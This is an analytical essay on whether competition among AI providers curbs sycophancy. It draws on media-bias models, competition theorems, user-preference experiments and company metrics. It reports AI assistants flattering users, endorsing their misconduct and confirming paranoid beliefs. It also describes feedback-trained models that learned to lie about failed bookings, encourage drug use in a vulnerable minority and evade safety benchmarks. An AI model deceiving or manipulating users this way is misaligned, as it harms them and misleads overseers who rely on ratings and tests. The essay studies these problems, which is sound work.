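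A mixed audience can also lead a newspaper to report truthfully. In the model, this happens when half its readers lean each way, because any slant that impresses one half puts off the other. Readers may instead split between two papers that slant in opposite directions. An assistant's users don't need to split up, because the same assistant can tell each person in an argument that they are right.

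### Readers who enjoy agreement

The economists Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer published a different model in 2005, in which readers like to see their beliefs confirmed but also dislike slant in itself. A reader's satisfaction falls with the square of the slant and with the square of the gap between the report and their belief. If χ is the weight on slant and φ the weight on that gap, the reader's favorite report lies a fraction φ/(χ + φ) of the way from the facts to the belief.

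Suppose a shop owner expects a second shop to earn $100,000 a year, and an honest forecast would be $20,000. If the owner dislikes slanted forecasts and being contradicted equally, the most satisfying forecast is $60,000. A monopolist would offer that forecast at a high price, and competitors would offer it for less. So when readers share a belief, competition lowers the price without making the reports more accurate. When readers hold different beliefs, competing newspapers move towards opposite extremes, though someone who read them all could still work out the truth.

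The two models differ most clearly in how readers react when a rival exposes a newspaper's slant. In Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, the reader thought the newspaper was accurate and now trusts it less, while in Mullainathan and Shleifer's, the reader bought it for comfort and has no reason to leave. In their 2008 essay, Gentzkow and Shapiro conclude that competition probably discourages outright distortion and the omission of major facts. They are less sure about subtle spin, which is harder to expose. Much flattery of a business plan is this kind of spin.

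An owner who wanted an honest forecast is manipulated by a slanted one, but a reader who knowingly gives up some accuracy for comfort is not. Exposure therefore works best against slant that users would mind, provided someone manages to expose it.

### Theorems about competing AI providers

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines whether competition could make AI providers serve users well even if every provider has its own goals. In one example, a doctor consults AI systems built by several drug companies. Each company wants patients to recover but also wants to sell its own drugs. Since a prescription for one company's drug is a lost sale for the others, these biases cancel out when the companies' goals are averaged, leaving the doctor's goal.

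In general, they require some weighted average of the providers' goals to be within a small error ε of the user's goal, whatever the user does and whatever the facts are. Each provider first commits to a policy, a fixed rule for how its system will answer, much as a company releases a trained model. The user observes these policies, uses the systems as well as possible and then acts.

Collina and colleagues study Nash equilibria, in which no provider can do better by changing only its own policy. They prove that in every such equilibrium the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned provider. The theorem also requires that the user would act the same way whichever provider gave the ideal advice. This requirement is met if any one provider could tell the user enough to find the best action.

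To prove this, suppose one provider switched to the policy that is ideal for the user. In equilibrium, no provider would gain from this switch, so the weighted average of their gains is zero or less. But that average is almost the same as the user's gain, because the weighted average of the providers' goals is almost the user's goal. The user would therefore gain almost nothing from the switch.

A second theorem allows for a user who sometimes picks a worse action, but its guarantee is weaker and it needs further assumptions about what the user and the providers know. In a third theorem, the user evaluates every provider and then deals only with the best one, and the 2ε guarantee holds without the requirement about who gives the advice.

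The averaging works only if the providers' biases differ. Suppose every provider gains an amount b, on the same scale as the user's benefit, whenever the shop owner goes ahead, because a new business will send it more paid questions. Every weighted average then contains b, so the smallest possible ε is b/2 and the guarantee weakens by b. AI companies may all benefit from users who feel encouraged, unlike drug companies, which want different prescriptions.

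Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, extend the theory to many users with different goals. They assume that each provider's goal is roughly a sum of parts, one for each user, and that for each user, some positive combination of the providers' parts for that user matches the user's goal. If providers can set a different policy for each user, every user does nearly as well as with a perfectly aligned provider that knew only what all these providers know. With separate policies, a provider can win over a badly served user without changing what it tells anyone else.

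If providers must use one policy for everyone, the same assumptions allow an equilibrium in which nobody learns anything useful. Collina and colleagues give an example in which two providers know the answer to a question that matters to two users. Each provider mildly wants one user to know the answer and strongly wants the other not to. Any disclosure would reach both users, so neither provider discloses anything.

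A stronger condition restores the guarantee under a single policy. Each provider's goal must be close to a positive combination of the users' own goals, and some policy, such as revealing everything, must be best for all users at once. Even then, one new user with different preferences can ruin the outcome for everyone else, whereas with personal policies existing users keep their guarantee when someone new arrives.

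To see whether such conditions are realistic, Collina and colleagues used opinion surveys, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Mixtures of models matched the groups' answers better than the best single model, and the match improved as the researchers added models. But the models were not competing for users. The researchers also measured average errors, whereas the theorems depend on the worst case. Survey answers also aren't evidence of whether all providers profit from pleasing people.

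### Users who misjudge the benefit

Personalisation helps users in these theorems, but in the newspaper model it lets a source slant its reports towards each reader separately. The results differ because a newspaper reader has only the reports to go on, while the user in the theorems knows each provider's policy and how much good it would do them. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the user forms correct beliefs and uses the systems optimally. They suggest that people learn about a policy from how a product has answered them and others in the past. That is plausible for scripts, but a user who gets pleasant advice for years may learn only that the assistant is pleasant.

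The proof relies on the user recognising an improvement when a provider offers one. Suppose a candid assistant's advice is worth 0.8 to the shop owner but seems worth 0.6, while a flattering assistant's advice is worth 0.5 but seems worth 0.7. The user in the theorem would choose the candid assistant, but the shop owner would choose the flattering one, so a provider that switched from flattery to candour would lose the owner's business.

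*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) includes a simple formula for this kind of misjudgement. The chance that someone uses an assistant is exp(−γ(1 − s)d²), where d is the gap between the person's values and the assistant's model of them, γ is how strongly the person reacts to that gap, and s is how far sycophancy hides it. If γd² is 1 and nothing hides the gap (s = 0), the chance of use is 37 percent. If sycophancy hides nine-tenths of the gap's effect (s = 0.9), the chance rises to 90 percent, although the assistant is no better. The formula assumes that sycophancy hides the gap, so these figures are not evidence that it does.

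Some customers closely resemble the user in the theorems. An employer can test several assistants on past cases whose outcomes it knows, then sign a contract with the one that did best. Someone asking two assistants about personal plans has no known outcomes to check the answers against.

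## Do people prefer assistants that agree with them?

Competition can correct flattery or encourage it, depending on whether users like it. Researchers have tested this directly since 2025, with results that seem to conflict. Participants in some experiments preferred the more sycophantic assistant, while those in others liked it slightly less. Much of the apparent conflict arises because the experiments compared the sycophantic assistant with different alternatives.

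### Flattery against condemnation

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 language models side with people who describe their own behaviour. They used 3,027 general requests for advice, 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, and 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their conduct. They chose only posts whose writers the forum had blamed. Their main result is that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did.

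The figures behind the 49 percent point to a difference in percentage points rather than a ratio. Human advisers endorsed the asker's conduct in 39 percent of the general requests, and the models' average was "48%" higher. The chart labels each model with its difference from the human 39 percent, so the models must have endorsed about 87 percent. If the 48 percent were a ratio, they would have endorsed only 58 percent. On the Reddit posts, the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of cases and humans never did, so a ratio can't be calculated. The rate for harmful acts was 47 percent, and the average of 48, 51 and 47 is 49.

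The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero only because the researchers selected posts that way. The other two rates exclude answers that took no clear side, which left only 885 of the general requests for a typical model. In a preprint with the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) also counted clear endorsements as a share of all answers. By that measure, almost every model still endorsed more often than people did, but two small models, from Mistral and Qwen, fell below the human rate on general advice.

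The team then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in one of four Reddit disputes and read a reply that either took their side or blamed them. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict from their own lives and discussed it with a chatbot for eight turns.

On a seven-point scale, people who discussed a real conflict with the flattering chatbot rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than those who used the critical one. They were also 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, where they reached 2.04 and 1.45 points. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50 percent of the flattered group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 percent of the rest.

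Participants also preferred the flattering replies. Across the experiments, they rated these replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, and after the live chats they were 13 percent more willing to return with similar questions. Few seem to have recognised the flattery. In their written reflections, 7 percent of the flattered participants described the AI, unprompted, as objective or unbiased, almost the same as the 8 percent in the critical group.

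According to the preprint, the researchers in the live experiment told one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The flattering version was realistic, since it endorsed users about as often as GPT-4o and GPT-5 did when the researchers ran them on the same conversations. However, few companies would sell an assistant that condemns whatever its users have done. The experiment therefore shows that people prefer an ordinary level of agreement to condemnation, but it provides little evidence about whether they would reject a balanced assistant.

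Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often read neutral replies as approval. They also had no comparison group without a chatbot. The 1.04-point gap could therefore have arisen because flattery made people surer of themselves, condemnation made them less sure, or both.

### Ordinary assistants against more flattering ones

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, in which the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann compared an ordinary assistant with a more flattering one and with no assistant. Their 1,500 participants each faced ten of 30 tasks, such as sharing money with a stranger, investing savings or estimating a tax bill.

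Participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them either to decide immediately or to chat first for up to four minutes with GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2. The more flattering version of each model had one extra instruction, to help people feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

Even the ordinary assistant was sycophantic. In an average conversation, 62 percent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77 percent for the more flattering version. To see how this affected decisions, Conlon and Schwardmann measured the gap between the final choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions. Without a chat, the gap was about 1.03 standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's choices vary. The ordinary assistant narrowed the gap by 0.22, or about a fifth, while the more flattering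 version had no clear effect on it.

The result surprised most of the 249 researchers who had tried to predict it. Of these, 82 percent expected a sycophantic assistant to widen the gap. But more than a third of the points the ordinary assistant raised went against the participant's leaning, and these were the points the participant was most likely to have overlooked. On tasks with a correct answer, the assistant reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations.

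Participants did not prefer the more flattering version. On five-point scales, they rated it 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, though that difference was not statistically significant. These effects are all tiny. GPT-5.2 scored 0.18 points higher than GPT-4o for usefulness, so a better model mattered more to participants than the amount of flattery.

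Few of these tasks put anyone's self-image at stake. Someone who misjudged a lottery has less to defend than someone who treated a sister badly. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy may have stronger effects where identity or ego is involved. Their participants were less interested in discussing moral tasks with the AI than in discussing tasks with a correct answer, which suggests that they wanted help more than comfort.

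The two economists also looked for a trend across the market. They sent the experiment's 60 standard opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and counted the supporting and opposing considerations in each first reply. Every model gave more support than opposition, though about 65 percent were less sycophantic than the experiment's ordinary assistant. The first few models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but since 2024 the upward trend has been small and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Even if that trend were real, models would take about ten years to become as sycophantic as the more flattering version of the experiment's assistant.

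This is good evidence against a simple race to flatter, in which each company outdoes the last. It counts equally against the expectation that competition will remove flattery, because the companies had competed for years and every model tested was still sycophantic. The comparison uses only first replies, so it can't detect flattery that builds up over a long conversation or depends on what an assistant remembers about the user. It also includes no models released after the paper appeared in May 2026.

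### Less agreeable assistants

The ratings in Conlon and Schwardmann's study can't show whether users would accept an assistant less sycophantic than the ordinary one, because the study didn't include one. Naveed and Fain (2026) tested one in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, using four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model: unmodified, mildly sycophantic, strongly sycophantic and "objective". Naveed and Fain told the objective version to put accuracy before agreement, to remain respectful, and to hold its position unless the user offered new evidence or a good reason.

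First, each version answered questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, while a simulated user kept arguing for a different answer.

| Version | Correct final answers under pressure | Correct answers on a general knowledge test, without pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | 53.0% |
| Unmodified | 59.6% | 54.3% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 53.6% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 53.6% |

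The scores without pressure are nearly identical, so the instructions affected how readily the model abandoned a correct answer without changing its ability to find one. The unmodified model's score under pressure also shows how much accuracy an ordinary user can lose by insisting on a mistake.

Naveed and Fain then had 200 people each discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should be standard, with one of the four versions. On five-point scales, the objective version scored 0.78 points lower than the unmodified one for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The two sycophantic versions did not differ significantly from the unmodified one on any of these measures. But with only about 50 people in each group, the study could have missed a small preference either way.

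These results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. The accuracy scores come from the simulated arguments, and the ratings come from conversations about opinions, where participants never saw an assistant abandon a correct answer. Participants may also have disliked the objective version's manner more than its disagreement. Naveed and Fain say they cannot separate the two. If manner explains most of the penalty, a company could remove most of it by teaching an assistant to disagree more gracefully.

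Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, came closer to isolating the effect of agreement. They gave flattering, neutral and challenging versions of GPT-4o the same instructions about tone. Because the model tends to flatter even without instructions to do so, they removed any remaining validation from the neutral version's replies in a second step.

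In one of their experiments, 500 people briefly discussed a personal situation with all three versions, unlabeled and in random order. Afterward, 54.6 percent chose to continue with the flattering one, well above the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say their choice had understood them best, but no more likely to say it had given the most useful advice. In a separate experiment with 391 people, the flattering version scored higher than the neutral one for emotional support and validation, but not for information.

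Gentzkow and Shapiro's theory left open whether people rate agreement highly because they enjoy it or because they take it as a sign of competence. Ibrahim and colleagues' participants mostly seem to have enjoyed it. Cheng and colleagues also found evidence for the second explanation, since flattered participants had more trust in the assistant's capability, so both reasons probably matter.

The preference did not fade quickly. Ibrahim and colleagues also followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some had 12 conversations with an assistant about personal matters, and a control group had none. People with the flattering assistant felt better understood from the start, and the feeling grew even though the assistant remembered nothing from one conversation to the next. About 84 percent of people with an assistant completed every session, with no significant difference between versions of the assistant.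 But they received a bonus for finishing, so the completion rate is weak evidence of whether paying customers would stay.

The same team ran a further experiment with 1,099 people. After one conversation about a conflict, people who had used the flattering assistant did not blame the other person more than people who had used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking the other person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues measured different outcomes, but these are close enough to suggest that some of the effect they found came from the condemning chatbot.

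### Does demand hold flattery where it is?

The ratings fit together if users do not reward more flattery than current assistants already provide, but penalise less.

| Experiment | Comparison | What participants preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Endorsing the user's conduct or condemning it | Endorsing |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Ordinary or more flattering | Ordinary, by a very small margin |
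| Naveed and Fain | Unmodified or sycophantic | No significant difference |
| Naveed and Fain | Unmodified or objective | Unmodified, by 0.64 points for satisfaction |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Flattering, neutral or challenging | Flattering, chosen by 54.6 percent |

Mullainathan and Shleifer's model of newspaper readers predicts this kind of pattern. In their model, readers most like a report that falls between the facts and their own beliefs. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current AI models may already be close to the level of validation that users like most.

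The paper's own data can't show which share of supporting considerations users like most, because they cover only two shares, 62 and 77 percent. Participants liked 62 percent slightly better. If satisfaction falls with the square of the distance from a favourite share, the favourite must be below the midpoint, which is about 70 percent. It could be 65 percent, in which case users would like a little more flattery than they got at 62 percent, or it could be 50 percent, in which case they would be happiest with a balanced assistant.

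The other experiments suggest that users most prefer assistants that are somewhat more agreeable than neutral, at least in conversations about opinions and personal problems. If so, demand discourages extreme flattery but sustains milder flattery. A company that made its assistant more candid before its rivals did would risk lower ratings. This would also explain why sycophancy has barely changed since 2024, although companies' efforts to limit it could have kept it steady.

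A better test would have the same people ask practical and personal questions of two equally warm assistants, one ordinary and one slightly less agreeable. Both kinds of question matter because the amount of agreement people prefer probably varies by subject. Someone who wants a blunt correction to a tax estimate may want sympathy after a quarrel, and the same assistant can provide both. Competition could then reduce flattery in one kind of conversation and preserve it in another, and an average across all subjects would hide the difference.

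People also differ in which assistant they prefer, which the averages don't show. In Ibrahim and colleagues' study, 54.6 percent of participants chose the flattering assistant and the rest did not. A company could serve both groups by letting users choose a style. This would help people who want candour, but it would do less for someone like the shop owner, who would probably choose the assistant that seemed to understand the plan best.

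### What users do when they notice flattery

People can recognise flattery when it is strong and someone asks them about it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots 2.32 standard deviations more sycophantic than less sycophantic ones, a very large difference. But in ordinary conversation, people don't have a questionnaire directing their attention to flattery.

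*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examines what people do when they notice an assistant's flattery for themselves. It draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum about ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. Some users spotted flattery by testing the assistant on things they already knew. One user building a startup proposed deliberately weak business ideas and found that ChatGPT endorsed them all. Others asked several assistants the same question, or noticed that ChatGPT reversed its answer whenever they objected.

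Many of these users then tried to fix the problem themselves. They told the assistant to challenge their reasoning, or worded questions to hide the answer they hoped for. Some learned to skip the compliments. Others switched to a competing assistant, and a few stopped discussing personal matters with AI.

These responses put very different amounts of pressure on a company. The company loses a subscription when a user switches, but a user who writes custom instructions or skims past the praise keeps paying, and may use the product more because it now works better. The company could learn from studying the instructions, but this user would look satisfied in its retention figures. The users who take these precautions have already noticed the flattery, so their efforts do little for those who haven't.

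Opinion on flattery was divided even among people who post about it on a ChatGPT forum, who are not typical users. Noshin and colleagues used word lists to estimate that about 9.5 percent of the discussion expressed negative feelings about sycophancy or related behaviour and about 10 percent expressed positive ones.

### Is a satisfied user harmed?

Someone who trusts the market could accept all these results and still question whether users are harmed. Users who prefer an agreeable assistant are getting what they want, and telling them to want something else can seem patronising. Some of the Reddit users made this case well. People who were isolated or recovering from trauma valued the validation, and a mental health practitioner defended GPT-4o for recognising how much courage it takes to seek help. Another user compared its manner to "unconditional positive regard", which the psychotherapist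 Carl Rogers considered essential to therapy.

Some of the experiments also support the objection. Conlon and Schwardmann's ordinary assistant was sycophantic and still improved people's decisions. In a second study by Naveed and Fain, 198 people drafted emails and revised them with feedback from one of the four versions. An automated grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails, so flattering feedback did not measurably make them worse.

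The objection holds for people like the runner who wanted a pep talk, but the shop owner was just as satisfied. Evidence about later regret, informed choice and measured outcomes can distinguish the two cases, which a rating at the end of the conversation can't do.

High ratings from the early months can miss later regret, so researchers can ask users again after they have lived with the consequences. ChatGPT's praise convinced one Reddit user that a project would succeed. When the user realised that the praise was just flattery, they felt foolish, lost all motivation and gave up the project.

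One person's regret is an unreliable guide to whether the advice they followed was good. A shop owner may regret following sound advice because roadworks kept customers away, while another may never regret a reckless plan because it happened to succeed. Random assignment, as in an A/B test, balances this kind of luck between groups if the trial is large enough. Suppose that in such a trial, 40 percent of owners given flattering advice regretted their decision a year later, compared with 30 percent of those given candid advice. The ten-point difference would be due to the flattery, though no individual owner could tell whether it had harmed them. Even this comparison would miss owners who never learned that their plan had been weak, or who defended the decision because they had made it.

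If people understand how an assistant flatters them and what that does to them, and still choose it, it is not manipulating them. Participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' study tried all three versions before choosing, which is more than most customers do. But the versions had no labels, and nobody told participants how flattery might affect them later. The researchers propose testing whether such information would change people's choices.

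Market correction might miss manipulation that pleases users, because what people say they want differs from what they reward. Naveed and Fain cite an international survey by Coelho and Hale in which people mentioned truthfulness more often than any other value they wanted from AI. Yet the version Naveed and Fain designed to put accuracy first received the lowest ratings.

Understanding the risk doesn't necessarily protect people from it. In one of Cheng and colleagues' experiments, participants who believed an AI had written a reply trusted it less than those who believed a human had, but flattery swayed both groups equally. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people who named flattery as a drawback of AI responded to the assistant much as everyone else did. An informed choice can therefore show that a user accepts flattery, but not that they will judge its content correctly.

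Researchers can also compare randomly chosen groups on something other than their opinion of the assistant. Conlon and Schwardmann's more flattering version made participants more certain of their answers than the ordinary version did, which would feel to a user like better advice. But it seems to have improved their accuracy less, though that difference was not significant in every analysis.

Ibrahim and colleagues found a similar split over three weeks. People who used the flattering assistant found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterward than people who used the neutral one. But they were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). The difference is small, and the measure was exploratory and self-reported. They spent no less time with others, and the researchers found no effect on their emotional well-being. Still, a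 company that collected only ratings of the conversations would have concluded that the flattering version was better for its users.

Someone also has to decide which outcomes count as benefits. Cheng and colleagues count willingness to apologise as one. That is reasonable for the imagined disputes, where the Reddit forum had blamed the person whose role participants took. The real conflicts are harder to judge because the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous ones and heard only one side, so some participants who refused to apologise may have been right. In other cases, someone who was owed an apology did not get one and had no conversation to rate.

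## Can a company's own measurements reveal manipulation that users enjoy?

A company that runs an assistant can observe far more than any experimenter, because it has millions of conversations and knows which users came back. But most of its measurements record how users reacted, and users react well when the assistant misleads them in a way that pleases them.

| Measurement | What the company learns | After the assistant praises the shop owner's weak plan |
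|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Whether a user liked a conversation enough to say so | A thumbs up |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of two answers a user prefers | The owner probably picks the one that praises the plan |
| Retention | Who returns, and how often | The owner returns for help with the lease |
| Complaints | Faults that users notice and blame on the product | Nothing |
| Survey straight after the chat | How satisfied the user feels | High satisfaction |
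| Survey a year later | How the user feels after living with the result | Perhaps regret, if the owner still answers |
| Offline test | How the assistant answers a fixed set of questions, as graded by experts or another model | Flattery, if somebody thought to include a weak plan |

Even a user who sees through the flattery may barely affect these figures. In the study by Noshin and colleagues, some of those who stopped discussing personal matters with ChatGPT kept using it for practical tasks, so they still count as active customers. A company that tracked topics separately would see their personal conversations stop, but it would see the same thing if their lives had got easier.

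### How an average hides a harmed minority

Suppose 2 percent of users are vulnerable, perhaps because they are lonely or easily convinced, and a new version of the assistant tells them whatever they hope to hear. Their approval rises from 70 to 90 percent, while everyone else's stays at 70 percent. Average approval rises to 70.4 percent, so the harm looks like a small improvement. An A/B test needs roughly 210,000 rated conversations in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that small. A start-up would probably miss the change, and a large company that detected it would take it as a reason to release the new version.

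Splitting average approval by type of user helps only partly. The company would find a 20-point jump in one small group, which is odd enough to make a curious analyst read some of the conversations. But a company that investigates only falls in approval would never look into the jump, and any company would need to know in advance which group to separate from the rest.

That group can be much smaller than 2 percent. According to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*, OpenAI estimated that in any given week 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's users show signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Among 800 million weekly users, that is about 560,000 and 1.2 million people. If approval among users with signs of psychosis or mania rose by 20 points, the overall average would rise by 0.014 points.

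### An experiment with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether training on users' ratings could produce this pattern by itself. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained open model from Meta. Other language models simulated the users and rated each conversation thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers trained the assistant on those ratings, ran new conversations with the simulated users, and repeated the cycle until approval stopped rising.

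In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something harmful, such as taking drugs. In another, users asked for a ticket but could not see that the booking tool had failed. Others asked whether to do something risky, such as trying cigarettes, or asked political questions that revealed their own opinions. Within a few cycles, the assistant was encouraging the drug use, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the drawbacks of risky choices, and agreeing with extreme political views.

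In those runs, every simulated user rewarded bad answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. The team therefore repeated the therapy setting with a mix of users, only some of whom were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when such users made up 2 percent of the mix, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else sensible advice. This model scored the same on published tests for sycophancy and toxic language as it had before the training.

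The obvious safeguards worked poorly. Williams and colleagues added conventional safety data to every training round, and in some runs it made up three-quarters of the data. This did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations but improved the model's scores on published tests, so a developer who relied on those scores would have been reassured. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each training round worked better in some settings and badly in others.

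The experiment involved no real people. A language model played the exploitable users, following the researchers' instructions. The researchers concede that their risky-choices setting is unrealistic. They got similar results with Google's Gemma 2 models, which are up to about three times as large as the Llama model. The experiment is good evidence that training on ratings can lead a model to single out a small group of users without anyone choosing a target, but it does not estimate how often this happens in commercial training.

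Later research has mostly examined where ordinary sycophancy comes from, and the findings are less consistent. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) reviews evidence for and against the view that it comes from training on human preferences. An analysis of Anthropic's preference data found that matching a user's views was among the best predictors of which answer people chose. Another study found sycophancy in models trained only to predict text, but a later check did not find the same in OpenAI's models. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces fully open models through every stage of training and concludes that their sycophancy arose mainly as they learned to predict text and imitate example answers, before any training on preferences.

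That is consistent with the work of Williams and colleagues, who repeatedly trained a model on ratings from people it could exploit. But it means a company can't count on eliminating flattery by keeping user ratings out of training.

### Real conversations that users liked

The best evidence from real users comes from inside an AI company. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, they had language models classify the conversations and summarise the common patterns. They looked for what they call disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act in ways that do not fit their values.

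Anthropic estimates that severe cases were rare, at about one conversation in 1,300 for beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgements and one in 6,000 for actions. At 100 million conversations a day, the rate for beliefs alone would mean about 76,000 severe cases daily. Moderate or severe cases made up roughly 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1 percent of those about software. When beliefs were at risk, the assistant had usually validated what the user already thought. It made things up much less often. Some users already suspected that someone was watching them, and Claude emphatically confirmed the suspicion over dozens of messages.

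Not all of this is manipulation. A user who asks for a breakup message and sends it word for word may, on reflection, be happy to have done so.

The researchers then classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. For each of the three kinds of harm, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

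Once users had acted, ratings fell for some kinds of harm but not others. Users gave below-average ratings when they appeared to have adopted a judgement or taken an action that did not fit their values. Some of them had sent a message that Claude drafted and regretted it at once. But users who had adopted false beliefs still rated their conversations above average, including some who had confronted people or ended relationships because of those beliefs.

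Both results follow partly from how the researchers found the cases. They identified many unwanted actions by the user's expressions of regret, and people who regret something tend to rate it badly. They identified false beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from people who are pleased. Anyone who regretted a message but never returned to the chat is missing. People who rate conversations may also differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Still, a company with only the ratings would have concluded that these conversations were going unusually well, whereas Anthropic found the problems by having a model read them.

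Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model (or reward model) that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies and generated 32 answers to each. When they chose the preference model's top-scoring answer from larger sets of answers, the share of disempowering replies changed little. A reward signal like this would neither create the problem nor remove it, so if flattery is already present before preference training begins, as *Don't Blame The Preferences* found, the flattery would remain.

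### What repairs leave behind

Suppose an assistant has 100 harmful patterns of behaviour. Users can easily spot 60 of them, and nearly all complaints are about those 60, spread roughly evenly. Engineers follow up the complaints and remove 90 percent of the obvious patterns. Complaints fall by about 90 percent, but harmful patterns fall by only 54 percent. The 40 hidden patterns, which were 40 percent of the total, are now 87 percent of the 46 that remain. A manager looking at the complaints could reasonably decide that the problem was nearly solved and move the engineers to other work.

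Trying to remove one form of manipulation can also lead the assistant to learn another. In the booking experiment, Williams and colleagues filtered out conversations that GPT-4o-mini judged harmful, and the assistant no longer learned to lie about failed bookings. Instead, it learned to talk users out of their trips, for example by asking whether they really wanted to travel in such weather. Cotra had predicted this kind of result in 2022.

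One simulated setting provides only modest support for that prediction, and filtering did reduce harm in other settings. The new behaviour may even be an improvement for the user, who is probably better off staying at home than arriving at the airport without a ticket. But unlike a missing ticket, it probably won't lead the user to complain.

### How A/B tests can favour flattery by accident

Daniel Paleka has argued that A/B testing can push an assistant towards retaining users even when nobody intends it. Companies update their assistants constantly, and an update meant to change one thing often changes others, such as how readily the assistant agrees. If a company releases only the updates that do well on user retention, it also keeps the side effects that help retain users. Paleka compares this to evolution, with updates in place of mutations. The assistant might come to agree more, end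 every answer by suggesting another question, or admit ignorance less often, making users less likely to try a rival.

Suppose a company tests 50 updates in a year. By accident, half make the assistant slightly more flattering and half make it slightly less so. If 60 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second pass the retention test, the company releases 15 updates that add flattery and 10 that reduce it. The assistant becomes more flattering by a net five updates, even though nobody asked for that.

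The same test also lets through updates that make the assistant more useful, since useful products keep customers too. Paleka thinks the effect has been small so far, because each A/B test produces one decision to release or not, whereas training adjusts a model using vast numbers of examples. This fits Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that sycophancy has hardly changed since 2024. Paleka thinks the pressure may grow, and points out that OpenAI bought Statsig, an A/B testing company, in September 2025.

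### Measuring for longer

Google had a similar problem with advertising. Showing more ads beside search results brings in more money immediately, so a short A/B test will favour it. But people who keep seeing poor ads learn to ignore them. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015) calls this ads blindness. One way to measure this learning is to show two randomly chosen groups different numbers of ads for several months, then show both the same ads. If one group still clicks less, the difference must come from what its members have learned.

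A company can't wait months before every decision, so the researchers also built a model that predicts the long-term effect from short-term figures. *Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a blog post about the work, reports that Google earned more in the long run by showing fewer ads and therefore halved advertising on mobile devices.

This is an encouraging precedent, because a company gave up immediate revenue once it had a better measurement. It worked because Google's users could tell good ads from bad. Someone who clicks on a poor ad lands on a poor page and knows within seconds, so the problem eventually showed up in users' behaviour. *Focus on the Long-Term*, the original paper, concludes in its abstract that user satisfaction is paramount. For the shop owner, however, satisfaction is misleading. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, people felt increasingly well understood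 by the flattering assistant, so a longer test of satisfaction would have favoured it even more.

Google's design would be more useful here if the final comparison measured something other than what users like. A company could give one group a flattering assistant and another a candid one for three months, then show both groups the same weak business plan and compare how many people in each group spot the problem with the rent.

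A company could also survey users later, but those with the most regrets are the most likely to have left. In the earlier example, 40 percent of owners given flattering advice and 30 percent of those given candid advice regretted their decision a year later. If each group has 100 owners, and half of those with regrets have cancelled their subscriptions and do not reply, the company will find regret among 20 of the 80 who reply in the first group (25 percent) and 15 of the 85 in the second (18 percent). The measured gap is about seven points, when the true gap is ten.

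The company can limit this by contacting everyone in the original trial, including former customers, and by asking about events as well as feelings. It is better to ask an owner whether the second shop is still open than whether they would recommend the assistant. Sharma and colleagues propose that companies also use long-term outcomes in training, and that assistants check in with users from time to time.

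### Testing before release

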